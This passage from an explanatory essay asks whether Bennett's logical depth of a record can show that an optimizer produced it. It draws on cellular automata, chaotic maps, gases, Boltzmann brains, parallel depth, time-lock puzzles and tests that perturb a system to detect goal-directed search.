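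Whether shortcuts exist also depends on the level of detail. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* describes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who grouped the cells of elementary automata into blocks and kept only some of the information in each block. For some automata, including Rule 110, they found groupings that exactly follow a simpler, predictable rule. A record of the blocks could then be shallow even if a record of the individual cells is deep.

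### Rows, fragments and rings

Even if Rule 30 has no shortcut, the logical depth of a full row grown from one cell is only modestly greater than the row's length. Growing a row of L cells takes about L²/4 cell updates, while printing it takes L steps. For example, a row of 40,001 cells appears after 20,000 steps of the automaton, or about 4 × 10^8 updates. Switching from one reasonable computer to another can square a running time, so this difference is too small to be reliable evidence of depth.

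A fragment of a much later row could be far deeper. The middle 40,000 cells of row 1,000,000,000, for example, depend on about half of the cells in the triangle above them, so computing them directly takes about 5 × 10^17 updates. The row number is easy to describe, so a program that prints the fragment verbatim is redundant by nearly 40,000 bits. If there is no shortcut, a toy robot that turned left for each 0 in the fragment and right for each 1 would leave a very deep behavior record without pursuing a goal.

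Another way to get more depth is to stop the row from growing. If 40,000 cells form a ring, with the last cell next to the first, the record stays at 40,000 bits however long the rule runs. A trillion steps take 4 × 10^16 updates. The ring has 2^40,000 possible states, so in principle it could run for up to that many steps before repeating, though many rules would repeat much sooner. Bennett likewise puts the longest relevant time for a system of N parts at about 2^N steps. But a ring doesn't guarantee depth. Rule 90's states remain easy to compute because its jumps also work on a ring, with the distances wrapping around.

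### Bennett's reversible automaton

*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* illustrates the growth of depth with an automaton whose next row depends on the last two. If exactly two of a cell's four nearest neighbors, two on each side, are black in the current row, the cell's next color is the opposite of its color in the previous row. Otherwise, its next color is the same as in the previous row. The cell's own color in the current row does not affect its next color.

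The rule is reversible, so if someone swaps the last two rows and keeps applying it, the automaton runs backwards through its whole history. Bennett started it from a repeating pattern with one defect, and an increasingly intricate wake spread out from there. He argues that the depth rises steadily at first because it reflects the length of the automaton's actual history.

A finite reversible automaton eventually returns to its starting state, but its depth disappears well before then. Suppose the automaton has 20,000 cells and its state consists of its last two rows, which take up 40,000 bits. Describing that state by its history requires the rule, the starting state and the number of steps. After about 2^10,000 steps, a typical step number takes about 10,000 bits, so a program that prints the state directly is still redundant by almost 30,000 bits. But if the automaton passes through most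 of its possible states before it returns, a typical step number late in the run takes nearly 40,000 bits. The history is then no shorter than a plain copy of the state, so the state is as shallow as a random string.

This happens even though a reversible rule destroys no information. Running the automaton backwards would recover the simple starting pattern, but only for someone who knew when to stop, and the number of steps, written out, is about as long as the state itself.

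## Depth in chaotic and other natural physical systems

A system is chaotic if tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Forecasting such a system far ahead requires extremely precise measurements. A forecast can fail simply because the forecaster doesn't know enough about the starting point, and no amount of computing makes up for that. The difficulty of forecasting a chaotic system therefore doesn't by itself show that its long-term behavior is deep.

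### A chaotic system that only moves digits

The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, which becomes 0.2. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point disappears, so 0.10110 becomes 0.0110 and then 0.110. An error in the starting number doubles at every step, because the digits the observer didn't measure move toward the front.

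Suppose an observer writes 0 when the number is in the lower half of the range and 1 when it is in the upper half. The record then lists the starting number's binary digits. Vitányi's *Algorithmic Chaos* points out that picking a random starting number is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each digit, so the record is random and therefore shallow. The review *Predictability*, following Ford, makes the same point in terms of program length. A program that gives k digits of the position after t steps has to supply t + k digits of the starting number, and if those digits are random, it has to contain them all.

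A deep starting number can make the record deep, but the map itself adds no depth. If the map starts from the fractional part of pi, the observer's second million entries are the second million binary digits of that number. *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity* (2017) likewise stresses how much the map's behavior depends on whether the starting digits are complex. On an ordinary computer, a starting number stored to 53 binary places runs out of digits and becomes exactly 0 after at most 53 doublings, so *Statistical Characterization of Erratic and Chaotic Processes through Their Extrema I. Thermodynamics* (2026) recommends generating the digits directly.

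### A shortcut through a million steps

The logistic map at parameter 4 replaces x with 4x(1 − x). From 0.3 it goes to 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225. It looks like a better candidate for depth, because each step multiplies long numbers together and doesn't just move digits. Yet Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann found a formula for its value after n steps:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x₀)

The formula works because sin²(2a) equals 4 sin²(a)(1 − sin²(a)). If x is the squared sine of an angle, each step of the map doubles the angle, so this is the doubling map written in a different variable.

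Using the formula requires a very precise angle. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) proved that an angle known to m decimal digits gives at least k correct digits of the result for up to (m − k) × log₂10 steps, or about 3.32 steps per extra digit. For ten correct digits after a million steps, the angle needs about 301,040 digits. Going step by step takes about the same precision, so the formula doesn't extend the range of a forecast, but it does save a lot of computing. For a million steps, it replaces a million multiplications of very long numbers with a square root, an arcsine and a sine, which together take perhaps as much computing as a few hundred such multiplications.

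The formula also gives a shortcut to the whole record. If the observer writes 1 whenever x is above one half and 0 otherwise, each entry is 1 exactly when two neighboring binary digits of arcsin(√x₀)/π differ, so computing about a million digits of that number is enough to produce the record. For a start of 0.3, the digits begin 001011 and the record begins 01110. Fast methods can compute a million digits of such a number in seconds, so the record's depth isn't much greater than its length.

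Parameter 4 is exceptional. *A note on Verhulst's logistic equation and related logistic maps* (2009) lists only two other parameters, 2 and −2, with known solutions of this type. *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* (2026) gives an arithmetic formula for every rational parameter and starting value, but the formula packs all the values up to step n into one enormous number, so it still requires computing them. At a parameter such as 3.7, a simple starting value might therefore produce a somewhat deep record. But the direct method takes t steps with numbers of up to about t digits, so the depth would be at most roughly the square of the record's length.

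### A gas in a box

The molecules of a gas also move chaotically. At equilibrium, a list of their positions and velocities is essentially random, so it is shallow no matter how long the gas has been in its container. According to *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011), someone who knows about equilibrium can get a typical state from a short simulation, while someone who doesn't would have to simulate the gas's entire history.

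Two lists that give 50 binary digits for each coordinate, made more than about a nanosecond apart, are not deep together. The first state determines the second, but the lists are in practice two random strings, because each collision in air magnifies a small error in a molecule's path by a factor of a few hundred. This uses up about eight binary digits, so after six or seven collisions the first list is no longer useful for predicting the second.

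A gas that starts in a pattern can become deep, at least in an idealized box. Suppose the molecules begin in regular rows with one out of place, nothing disturbs them, and they move among a finite set of positions so that a computer can follow them exactly. The gas soon looks disordered, but if there is no shortcut for computing its later state, its depth grows with every step. Bennett mentions a proof that hard spheres in a suitable periodic potential can carry out any computation, so a shortcut that works for every patterned start is very unlikely. As with his reversible automaton, the depth disappears once the elapsed time takes almost as many digits to write down as the state itself.

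Noise destroys the evidence much sooner. Suppose the state takes up a million bits, and a random disturbance flips one of them every thousand steps on average. A program that retraces the history must then list the disturbances, using about 20 bits for the location of each one and 11 for its time. After about 32,000 disturbances, or 32 million steps, this list is as long as the state. A program that just prints the state is then as good an explanation as the true history, so the significance has fallen to zero. After 16 million steps, the list is only half as long as the state, so the state could still be 16 million steps deep at a significance of nearly 500,000 bits.

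These errors do more damage than errors in copying a finished record, because the motion of the gas spreads each disturbance to more and more molecules. In a real box, vibrations and stray light constantly disturb the molecules, so a patterned starting state would leave no usable evidence of depth after a tiny fraction of a second.

### Rocks, the Sun and the Great Red Spot

Age alone doesn't make an object deep either. An old rock may contain a record of the time since it solidified, because radioactive atoms in it have been decaying at a known rate. After a billion years, about 86% of its original uranium-238 is left. But a computer can calculate this percentage with one exponential, without simulating the billion years. Chance determines which atoms decayed, so listing them adds random bits but no depth. Bennett says the rock is shallow because its history, though long, was uneventful.

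In the discussion after Bennett's talk, Zurek asked about a rival measure, thermodynamic depth, which depends on an object's actual history and not just on its present state. Bennett replied that an igneous rock would have a large thermodynamic depth, as he understood it, because its history involved a lot of dissipation. Its logical depth is small because a short computation can replace that history. An observer who has only the rock can therefore use logical depth as evidence, but would already need to know the rock's history to calculate its thermodynamic depth.

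The Sun's history was far more violent than the rock's, but *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* suggests that the Sun has kept very little of it. Its ratio of hydrogen to helium still indicates its age, but its hot, turbulent gas probably erases most other details fairly quickly, such as where the sunspots were on a particular day long ago. The solid Earth can preserve details of its own past for billions of years, and later events can build on them. So a system needs both an eventful history and memory to become deep.

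Bennett left open whether turbulence can produce depth without anything that resembles computing, genetics or error correction. His example was Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for well over a century. He asked whether the spot contains evidence of a nontrivial history or is not systematically different from the spot of a century ago. Astronomers have seen it shrink considerably since the late 1800s, but its width is a single number and might indicate its age as the uranium in a rock does. If a simulation that started from a made-up storm could produce a typical Red Spot after a few simulated years, the spot's long life would not be evidence of depth. The spot might be deep if the details of its currents depended on a long chain of earlier events that no shorter simulation could reproduce.

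### How dissipation and error correction preserve depth

A dissipative system continually produces entropy and passes it to its surroundings. The Earth does this by absorbing sunlight and radiating heat into space. Bennett saw explaining why such systems tend to organize themselves as a fundamental problem, and part of his answer is that they can retain information.

The Gibbs phase rule limits memory at equilibrium. For almost any setting of temperature, pressure and similar conditions, a material with short-range forces has just one most stable phase. Suppose a magnet stores a 0 by pointing down or a 1 by pointing up, and a weak outside field slightly favors up. If the magnet points down, random jostling will eventually produce an upward region big enough to grow and take over the whole magnet, which erases the stored bit. Bennett (2018) concludes in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and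 Wigner’s Friend* that the depth of a classical system of this kind stays bounded at equilibrium, however large the system is, though he allows for possible quantum exceptions.

This rule does not apply to dissipative systems. Bennett's example is a set of cellular automata devised by Andrei Toom. In the best-known one, each cell on a square grid takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbor and its eastern neighbor. Suppose every cell should be 1 but a 10-by-10 block has turned to 0. The cell at the block's northeast corner changes back first, because its northern and eastern neighbors are both 1, and the rest follow diagonal by diagonal. If no new errors occur, the block is gone after 19 steps. The grid can keep its stored value even if errors continue at a low rate and favor the wrong value.

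This correction has to be irreversible. Noise can turn one state into many others, so a correcting rule has to turn many states back into one. The information about which error occurred then has to leave the system, usually as heat. Peter Gács extended the idea to a one-dimensional automaton that can carry out any computation despite constant noise, and can even organize itself into such a computation from a uniform start. Noise therefore doesn't rule out depth in a system that pursues no goal, although Gács had to design his rule with great care.

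Toom's rule also makes it harder to separate optimizers from goal-free processes. It returns a disturbed grid to its stored value much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature, so it steers under the broader definition. But it only preserves what is already stored. If a noisy system contains a deep record, error correction may explain why the record has survived but not how it arose.

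### Counting steps in parallel

Logical depth counts every operation of a computer that does one thing at a time, so an object can seem deep just because it is large. In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, Jonathan Machta illustrates this with a deliberately crude estimate of the work needed to simulate the Sun and the Earth's biosphere. He multiplies the mass of each by the time it needs to reach a typical present state, which is 10^30 kilograms times a million years for the Sun and 10^20 kilograms times a billion years for the biosphere. By this estimate, the Sun takes ten million times as much work, although its relevant history is only a thousandth as long.

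Machta therefore proposes parallel depth, the average number of steps that the best possible program needs to generate a typical state of a system when many processors work at once. The number of processors may grow as a power of the system's size, and neither communication between them nor generating random bits adds to the step count. A million numbers, for example, can be added in 20 steps, because the processors first add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. If a system consists of independent parts, its parallel depth is that of its deepest part, so the Sun and the biosphere together are as deep as the biosphere alone, even though the Sun is much larger.

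Parallel depth applies to a probability distribution over states, whereas Bennett's logical depth applies to a single string, and the two can give completely different results. Machta suggests treating pseudorandom strings as random, which would give them no parallel depth. The result of a trillion rounds of hashing would therefore have none, although it is probably very deep by Bennett's definition.

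Chaos by itself appears to produce little parallel depth. Machta's *Sampling Chaotic Trajectories Quickly in Parallel* studies the logistic map at parameter 3.7, allowing an error of up to one part in ten million at every step. These errors grow to full size in only about 45 steps, so distant stretches of a trajectory are almost independent. Machta's method generates many stretches of about 228 steps at once, each from its own random start, then adjusts the values near the ends until the stretches join up. In his simulations, the number of parallel steps grew only with the logarithm of the trajectory's length. The method slows down as the parameter approaches the edge of the chaotic range, where states along the trajectory stay correlated for longer.

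### Which patterns can a computer grow quickly?

Several models in statistical physics produce intricate branching or clustered patterns, but their parallel depths differ widely. Mandelbrot percolation divides a square into four, randomly erases some of the quarters, and repeats this on the smaller squares. The random choices are all independent, so a parallel computer can make them simultaneously.

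Invasion percolation models water pushing oil out of porous rock. The water enters one pore at a time, always choosing the easiest one along its edge. A parallel algorithm can still work out the whole cluster quickly, because giving each pore a suitable waiting time produces the same final pattern and turns the problem into finding shortest paths. The same method works for the Eden model, in which a cluster grows at random places along its edge.

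In diffusion-limited aggregation, particles wander in from far away one at a time and stick where they first touch the cluster. Protruding branches grow faster because they catch more particles, so early accidents determine where the main branches go. In the internal version, the particles start at the center and stick when they first step outside the cluster, which keeps it almost circular. The Ising model of a magnet is a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. Its most intricate patterns appear at the critical temperature, above which the magnet loses its order.

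In this table, N is the number of particles and L is the width of the grid.

| Model | Parallel steps that suffice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelbrot percolation | A fixed number | Proved with an explicit circuit |
| Invasion percolation and Eden growth | A power of log N | Proved with an explicit algorithm |
| Internal diffusion-limited aggregation | About 10 for 10,000 particles and 13 for 40,000 | Found in simulations |
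| Three-dimensional Ising model at the critical temperature | Roughly L^0.5, apart from logarithmic factors | Found in simulations; no proof that fewer can't suffice |
| Two-dimensional diffusion-limited aggregation | Roughly N^0.58 | Found with a known algorithm; no proof that fewer can't suffice |

Diffusion-limited aggregation is the best candidate for substantial parallel depth. With a million particles, N^0.58 is about 3,000, so parallel computing still saves most of the million steps. Machta and Raymond Greenlaw proved that turning a given set of random numbers into a cluster by the growth rule is P-complete, by showing how to build logic gates out of growing branches. A very fast parallel method for this problem is therefore unlikely. But a program only has to produce typical clusters, and it might do so without following the growth rule. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity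 and Depth* notes that for some P-complete problems, random examples are easy to generate together with their solutions, and that nobody has the mathematical tools to prove that sampling must take many steps.

The Ising model's history is a reason for caution about estimates of depth. For more than three decades, researchers simulated the model mainly by flipping single spins, which takes roughly L² rounds at the critical temperature for a grid L spins wide. In 1987 Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang found a way to flip whole clusters of spins at once. Ignoring constants, this reduces the estimate for a three-dimensional grid 100 spins wide from around 10,000 rounds to around 10, even though the states are the same. A similar discovery could still make diffusion-limited aggregation look much less deep.

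The ability to do long computations doesn't guarantee depth either. In reversible aggregation, a particle gives off heat when it sticks, and the heat can later knock other particles loose. Researchers have shown that the right starting arrangement of particles can solve very hard, PSPACE-complete problems, but from a random start, the system almost always reaches equilibrium long before completing such a computation.

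By Bennett's measure, even diffusion-limited aggregation produces only modest depth relative to the length of the record, because an ordinary computer can grow a cluster of N particles in a number of steps that is at most a small power of N. Early accidents persist and shape everything that comes later, much as they do in evolution, but nothing scores the branches or chooses between them.

### Deep records produced by chance

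A record can also look deep by chance. In a million-bit record of a gas at equilibrium, every string is equally likely, and at most about one in 2^100, or 10^30, is compressible enough to be deep at 100 bits of significance. Even if the gas produced a completely new state every nanosecond, an observer would have to wait, on average, about 3,000 times the present age of the universe to see such a string. A solid object such as a fossil is far less likely to appear this way, because its atoms would also have to gather by chance.

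These odds are negligible in a laboratory, but they become a serious problem if the universe lasts forever at equilibrium. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann discussed the idea that the ordered world we see is a chance fluctuation in a much larger universe. The modern version is the "Boltzmann brain", a fluctuation just large enough to produce a working brain with false memories, which soon vanishes. Smaller fluctuations are far more likely than larger ones, so a brain that remembers a long history should arise by chance much more often than a world that actually had one.

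Bennett's 2018 talk illustrates the problem with an imaginary box around the Sun, a million light-years across, with perfectly reflecting walls. We would not notice the box for half a million years. Over an immense time, its contents would repeatedly return almost exactly to their present state. Far more often, only a patch the size of the solar system would return, surrounded by featureless gas. That patch would contain the same fossils, books and instrument readings as our solar system, but the billions of years of history they appear to record would not have produced them.

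Bennett's test for depth can't settle whether we are in such a patch. The test favors a slow but simple origin over a long list of lucky accidents, but in an eternal equilibrium the accidents outnumber the real histories, even though each one is extremely improbable. Bennett concludes that the inhabitants of any universe that will reach equilibrium must assume, without support from observation, that they live unusually early. Without this assumption, they couldn't infer evolution from a fossil, let alone an optimizer from a deep behavior record.

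Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack argue that the universe's late equilibrium state produces no Boltzmann brains, because nothing there could make a lasting outside record of them. Bennett and Jess Riedel reply that all our own experiences may be impermanent too, so something can happen without leaving a lasting record.

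## Telling search apart from other long computations

Depth makes a fast origin unlikely, but a slow origin can be an optimizer or a goal-free process. Among slow programs, the shorter ones are more plausible. Suppose the shortest search program for a record has 3,000 bits and the shortest goal-free program has 3,010. A monkey typing random bits is then 1,024 times as likely to type the search program. This ratio doesn't depend on which program runs longer, so extra depth doesn't favor the optimizer.

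In practice, nobody knows the shortest program of either kind. An observer might instead estimate how often each kind of source leaves deep records.

### How often a deep record comes from search

In a made-up example, an observer collects 10,000 records from different sources, and 1% of the sources search. Of the sources that search, 60% leave deep records, compared with 5% of the others.

| | Deep | Shallow | Total |
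|---|---|---|---|
| Sources that search | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other sources | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All sources | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a deep record comes from search is

(0.01 × 0.60) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.006 ÷ 0.0555 ≈ 11%

Here, a deep record raises the probability of search from 1% to 11%, and a shallow one lowers it to 0.4%. Depth is therefore evidence of search, but about eight in nine deep records still come from sources that don't search.

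The result depends much more on how often goal-free sources leave deep records than on how often optimizers do. If every optimizer left a deep record, the 11% would rise only to 17%. If the share of goal-free sources that leave one fell from 5% to 0.5%, it would rise to 55%. The share for goal-free sources is therefore the most useful thing to learn, and nobody has measured it.

The prior matters just as much. Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each, and assume that one of the two descriptions explains whatever the system does. With that prior, the probability that the same deep record came from search would be 92%. A prior of one half for "agent" may be reasonable for an object in a toy world built to contain both agents and devices, but it would be far too high for a collection of rocks.

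### Rocks, driftwood and broken glass

One way to tell search apart from other long computations is to use Wentworth's criterion, which counts data as optimized if a program that produces it by maximizing something is much shorter than any other program that produces it. Steve Petersen objected that he could also compress a rock much further if he knew the initial conditions and physical laws that led to its formation. He said this is plausibly the best way to compress everything. Such a program would work for rocks, driftwood and chess players, so it couldn't be used to distinguish them. It would also be slow, because it would have to simulate a long history.

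In the dialogue by Ramana Kumar and colleagues, Wentworth replied by proposing to measure compression given what the observer already knows. Physics itself can be written as an optimization, since by the principle of least action a system follows a path that minimizes a quantity called the action (or at least makes it stationary). An observer who knows this still doesn't know the initial conditions, so Wentworth would ask whether a second objective shortens the remaining description. Suppose that, given the laws of physics, the shapes in a pile of driftwood still take a million bits to describe. If the pieces form a sphere, a program that lists some and fits the rest into the gaps might need only 700,000. For an ordinary rock, no further objective is likely to save more bits than it takes to state that objective.

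He added that real optimizers rarely reach the best result, so quantilization might be a better model than maximization. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best thousandth of the candidates. In that case, stating the objective shortens the program by only about ten bits, and the program still has to specify the remaining bits that identify the chosen candidate.

Petersen pointed out that the reply makes an object's function depend on the observer's knowledge. Kumar rather liked this, because which patterns are real would still be objective once the starting knowledge is fixed. But this dependence means that two observers can agree on how deep a record is and disagree about whether an optimizer is the best model of it.

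Something can also be well modeled as optimized without having been optimized. Petersen imagined pieces of driftwood that fit together perfectly but washed up in one pile by chance. Wentworth said the pile would still be well modeled as the work of someone who wanted the pieces to fit, whatever its history. That case is too improbable to worry about, but Bennett's smashed pane of glass raises the same problem and is common. The fragments fit together with almost no gaps, so a program could list some of them and compute the matching edges of the others, even though nothing optimized them to fit. Depth helps with this case because a program can simulate the cracking of a pane quickly, which makes the fragments shallow.

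### Slow to find but quick to check

Many optimizers produce answers that are much easier to check than to find. In the hash puzzles, finding a number whose hash starts with 40 zero bits takes about a trillion evaluations, while checking it takes one. As far as anyone knows, the only way to check the output of a trillion successive rounds of hashing is to run them again. An observer looking for evidence of search could therefore require that a record be deep and also score well on an objective that is short to describe and quick to check.

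The objective needs to be both short and quick to check because every record perfectly satisfies the objective "match this record". For the 40,000-bit string left by the trillion rounds, an objective that contains the string is quick to check but as long as the string. Replacing the string with the 3,000-bit program that produces it makes the objective short, but checking it then takes a trillion rounds.

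An objective is evidence of a goal only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. An observer can compute the SHA-256 hash of any record, even a series of coin tosses, and declare that the goal was to produce a string with that hash. This objective is short and quick to check, and only about one string in 2^256 satisfies it. But stating the hash takes 256 bits, exactly as many as the objective saves, so it is no evidence of a goal. The test for the thousand puzzles takes a few thousand bits to state but saves 40,000, because random 40-bit answers would pass all of it with a probability of 2^−40,000.

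Even so, some goal-free computations pass. In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which force a solver to spend a long time on a computation. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a number n, and repeats this t times. The number n is the product of two primes that only the puzzle's creator knows. With n = 55 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The creator knows that 55 is 5 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so ten squarings turn 2 into 2^1,024. The creator divides 1,024 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which leaves a remainder of 24, and then only has to find the remainder when 2^24 is divided by 55, which is also 16.

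With large primes, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after roughly three and a half years of computing, but Rivest could check the answer almost at once. Fabrot's computer did one squaring after another and never compared any candidates.

Only someone who knows the primes can check a time-lock puzzle quickly, but anyone can check a verifiable delay function. In Benjamin Wesolowski's version, the machine again squares a starting number x repeatedly to get y = x^(2^t), keeping remainders modulo n. A hash of x and y then supplies a prime number ℓ. Dividing 2^t by ℓ gives a quotient a and a remainder r, and the machine publishes the proof π = x^a along with y. The checker works out r, which is quick, and tests whether

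π^ℓ · x^r = y

again modulo n. This holds for an honest answer because aℓ + r = 2^t. The exponents ℓ and r have at most a few hundred digits in binary, so the check takes hundreds of multiplications even if the computation took trillions. A machine that does this for 1,000 starting numbers leaves a long record that satisfies a short objective, is quick to check and was slow to produce, yet the machine did no searching. Cryptographers can attach similar short proofs to almost any computation, including the trillion rounds of hashing.

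Natural objects are unlikely to come with such proofs. In nature, the same problem arises with energy minima. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape whose area no small change can reduce. The objective, surface area, has a short description, and it is easy to check that small changes increase it. But the film settles in a moment, and a computer can find its shape quickly by repeatedly reducing the area, so the record is shallow. Other minima are harder to find. If someone dips two glass plates joined by pins into soapy water, the film forms a network that connects the pins. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest network for large numbers of pins, but the film usually gets stuck in a longer one.

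Bennett left open how far materials such as quasicrystals could have "computationally complex ground states" (states of lowest energy). Mathematicians have designed square tiles that, given the right first row, match along every edge only if they record a computer's whole run, one step per row. If each mismatch adds energy, the perfect tiling is the ground state, and anyone can check it edge by edge. But the tiling's depth wouldn't be much greater than its length, because it shows every step of the computation. The last row alone might be deep, but it can't be checked quickly without the other rows.

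The test also misses many optimizers. We can quickly confirm that each puzzle answer passes, but not that it is the smallest number that does. There is no known quick way to check that a chess move is the best one. An observer can easily check that the move doesn't lose the queen on the next turn, but a program that was only trying to keep its queen would pass that check as well as one that was trying to win. *From Grind to Grasp* relates this gap between an imperfect test and the true goal to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

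### The curve of depth against significance

A string's depth depends on the significance level, and the curve of depth against significance level might help show where the string came from. *On the logical depth function* (2013) shows that this curve never rises as the significance level increases. It starts at the running time of the string's shortest program. For a string of n bits, it is at most about n log n steps once the significance level allows a program that simply prints the string. The curve of every deep string must therefore fall somewhere, so the question is how it falls.

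For the thousand puzzles, the running time halves with every 1,000 bits added to the program. For the trillion rounds of hashing, it stays flat and then drops all at once. The difference arises because a search includes a test for correct answers, so a program that stores part of an answer can use the test to find the rest.

This suggests that a steady fall is a sign of search, but some optimizers have flat curves. Suppose a program improves a 40,000-bit design over a trillion rounds. In each round it computes two possible changes from the current design, scores both and makes the better one. The record contains only the final design. Knowing half of that design doesn't help much, because the design is one of countless good ones and depends on the whole path that led to it. Storing which change won would let a program skip some of the scoring, but 10,000 stored results would save only a hundred-millionth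 of the work. So the curve is about as flat as it is for goal-free iteration.

If there are only 10,000 rounds and scoring each pair of changes takes a billion steps, storing 5,000 of the results saves half the work, and storing all of them saves nearly all of it. The curve falls in a straight line, which matches neither of the two original shapes. But a machine without a goal could produce the same curve if it spent a billion steps in each round computing a single bit and then used that bit to alter its state.

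A goal-free process can also produce the steady fall. For example, 1,000 counters could count upward from zero while a circuit hashes each count together with the counter's own number. The first time a counter's hash starts with 40 zeros, a needle punches that count onto a paper tape. The counters keep running afterwards, unaffected by what was punched. The tape holds exactly the same string as the puzzle solver's list, so the two curves are identical. The curve therefore can't settle whether the needle is performing a search. It is reasonable to say that it is, since it ignores every count that fails the test, but that is a claim about the machine.

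### Changing the start and adding obstacles

An observer who can rerun the process has a better test, which is to change the starting point or add an obstacle and see whether the process still reaches its target. This test follows almost directly from the broader definition of an optimizer as a system that keeps heading for a small set of target states. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a related criterion from Kenton and colleagues, by which an agent is a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently.

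Suppose the puzzle solver has to type its answers into a box that an experimenter has set to refuse the first correct one. The solver continues to the next number that passes. If the experimenter flips one bit at the start of the trillion rounds of hashing, the hashing machine produces an unrelated string, and there is no target it can be said to have reached despite the change. The squaring machine is harder to tell apart from a search, because when it is given a new starting number, it produces a new result that passes the check for that number. But if the box refuses that result, the machine can't produce another.

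Two such tests can provide strong evidence of search. In the made-up collection of records, the odds of search given depth were 60 to 495. Suppose a source that searches still reaches its target after a disturbance 90% of the time, while other sources with deep records do so 10% of the time. One successful test then raises the probability of search from 11% to 52%, and a second raises it to 91% if the tests are independent. Their independence is doubtful, because a source that gets past one obstacle without searching may well get past the next in the same way. The second test should therefore be as different from the first as possible.

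Many simple things recover from disturbances. *Complexity and Dynamical Depth* (Deacon and Koutroufinis, 2014) discusses the hexagonal cells that form in a thin layer of oil heated from below. If a random disturbance damages the pattern, the pattern tends to grow back as long as the heating continues. Like thermostats, the cells recover without comparing alternatives. Their regular pattern is probably shallow, so the requirement of depth should exclude them.

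A harder case is a computer that runs the trillion rounds of hashing on error-correcting hardware. If a stray particle flips a bit in its memory, the hardware flips it back and the final string is unchanged. This process is deep and robust but has no goal. To distinguish it from search, the experimenter must change the problem, not just damage the machine. The experimenter should also name the target beforehand, or anything that happens to stay the same will count as one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a formal measure that makes the target explicit. It requires a causal model of how actions lead to outcomes, and it scores behavior against a known utility function or, if the right one is unknown, against a class of candidates.

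All of this requires more than one record. Bennett rejected computational universality as a measure of complexity because it is a property of a system rather than of a particular state. Whether a system would still reach its target from a different starting point is also a property of the system. Depth, however, is a property of a state, in this case the string the system left behind. A puzzle solver and a device that replays its answers can leave the same string, but a second record made under different conditions can distinguish them.

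Nobody can rerun the history behind a fossil, but independent evolution sometimes provides a second record. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, from different starting points. This convergence is better evidence of what selection favors than any measurement of a single eye could be.

### What counts as a search

There is no agreed definition of what it means for a program to contain a search, so even an observer who can inspect the program may be unable to tell whether it searches.

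Search is hard to distinguish from other computations because Stephen Kleene's normal form theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, implies that every computation is equivalent to a search. For any program and input, one can number all possible step-by-step histories of a computation and write a simple test for whether a history is correct and complete. The first history that passes ends with the program's output. Even the trillion rounds of hashing can be recast as a search in this way. The puzzle solver is also equivalent to a plain rule, which is to add one, hash and stop at 40 zeros.

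Kleene's version of a program is extremely slow, so one could require a program to generate and compare candidates as it runs. That requirement seems too broad, because it counts finding the largest number in a list as search. It may also exclude a program that follows a slope downhill, because that program only ever has one candidate. A neural network might compare several chess moves at once in a single pass, without any loop identifiable in its code.

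*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes definitions based on a particular structure, such as a "goal-slot" whose contents the model directly optimizes for. It notes that Ngo has discussed the problems with looking for an explicit goal or search algorithm inside a system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, concluding that neither detecting goals from behavior nor finding them in a model's internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations.

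That conclusion may be too strong for our purposes, since in any ordinary sense of the word, the puzzle solver searches and the squaring machine doesn't. But borderline cases are not rare. In the Bayesian calculation, "1% of sources search" could easily become 0.1% or 10% under another reasonable definition, so we have to define search before estimating how many sources do it.

### Dynamical depth

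Terrence Deacon and Spyridon Koutroufinis argue that measures like Bennett's apply to descriptions of a system and don't capture how its causes are organized. They instead propose "dynamical depth", which counts nested levels of organization and is unrelated to running time.

Processes on the lowest level only use up differences that something else has set up. A gas spreads out until it reaches equilibrium, and a clock runs until its spring has unwound. On the second level, a steady flow of energy or matter makes a system create new patterns, as the heated oil does. These patterns speed up the flow that sustains them and vanish when it stops. On the third level, several pattern-forming processes support one another. The paper's model of this level is the "autogen", a set of molecules that help produce each other and a by-product that assembles itself into a container around them. If something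 breaks the container open, the molecules can make more of themselves and re-form it, sometimes producing two autogens. Living things belong on this level or higher. There are no intermediate levels, so a system's dynamical depth is always a whole number.

This scheme distinguishes the oil from the bacterium, which a simple perturbation test may not do because both recover from damage. The oil depends on someone else to keep heating it, whereas the bacterium works to maintain the conditions it needs.

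Dynamical depth gives strange results as a test for optimizers, though. Deacon and Koutroufinis put all existing computers on the lowest level because, they argue, clockwork could in principle carry out the same operations. A machine that spends a year searching for the best design of a bridge thus ranks with a pendulum and below a pan of hot oil. The scheme detects self-maintenance, but an optimizer doesn't need to maintain itself. Applying the scheme also requires knowing how the system works, so an observer with only a record of its behavior can't use it.

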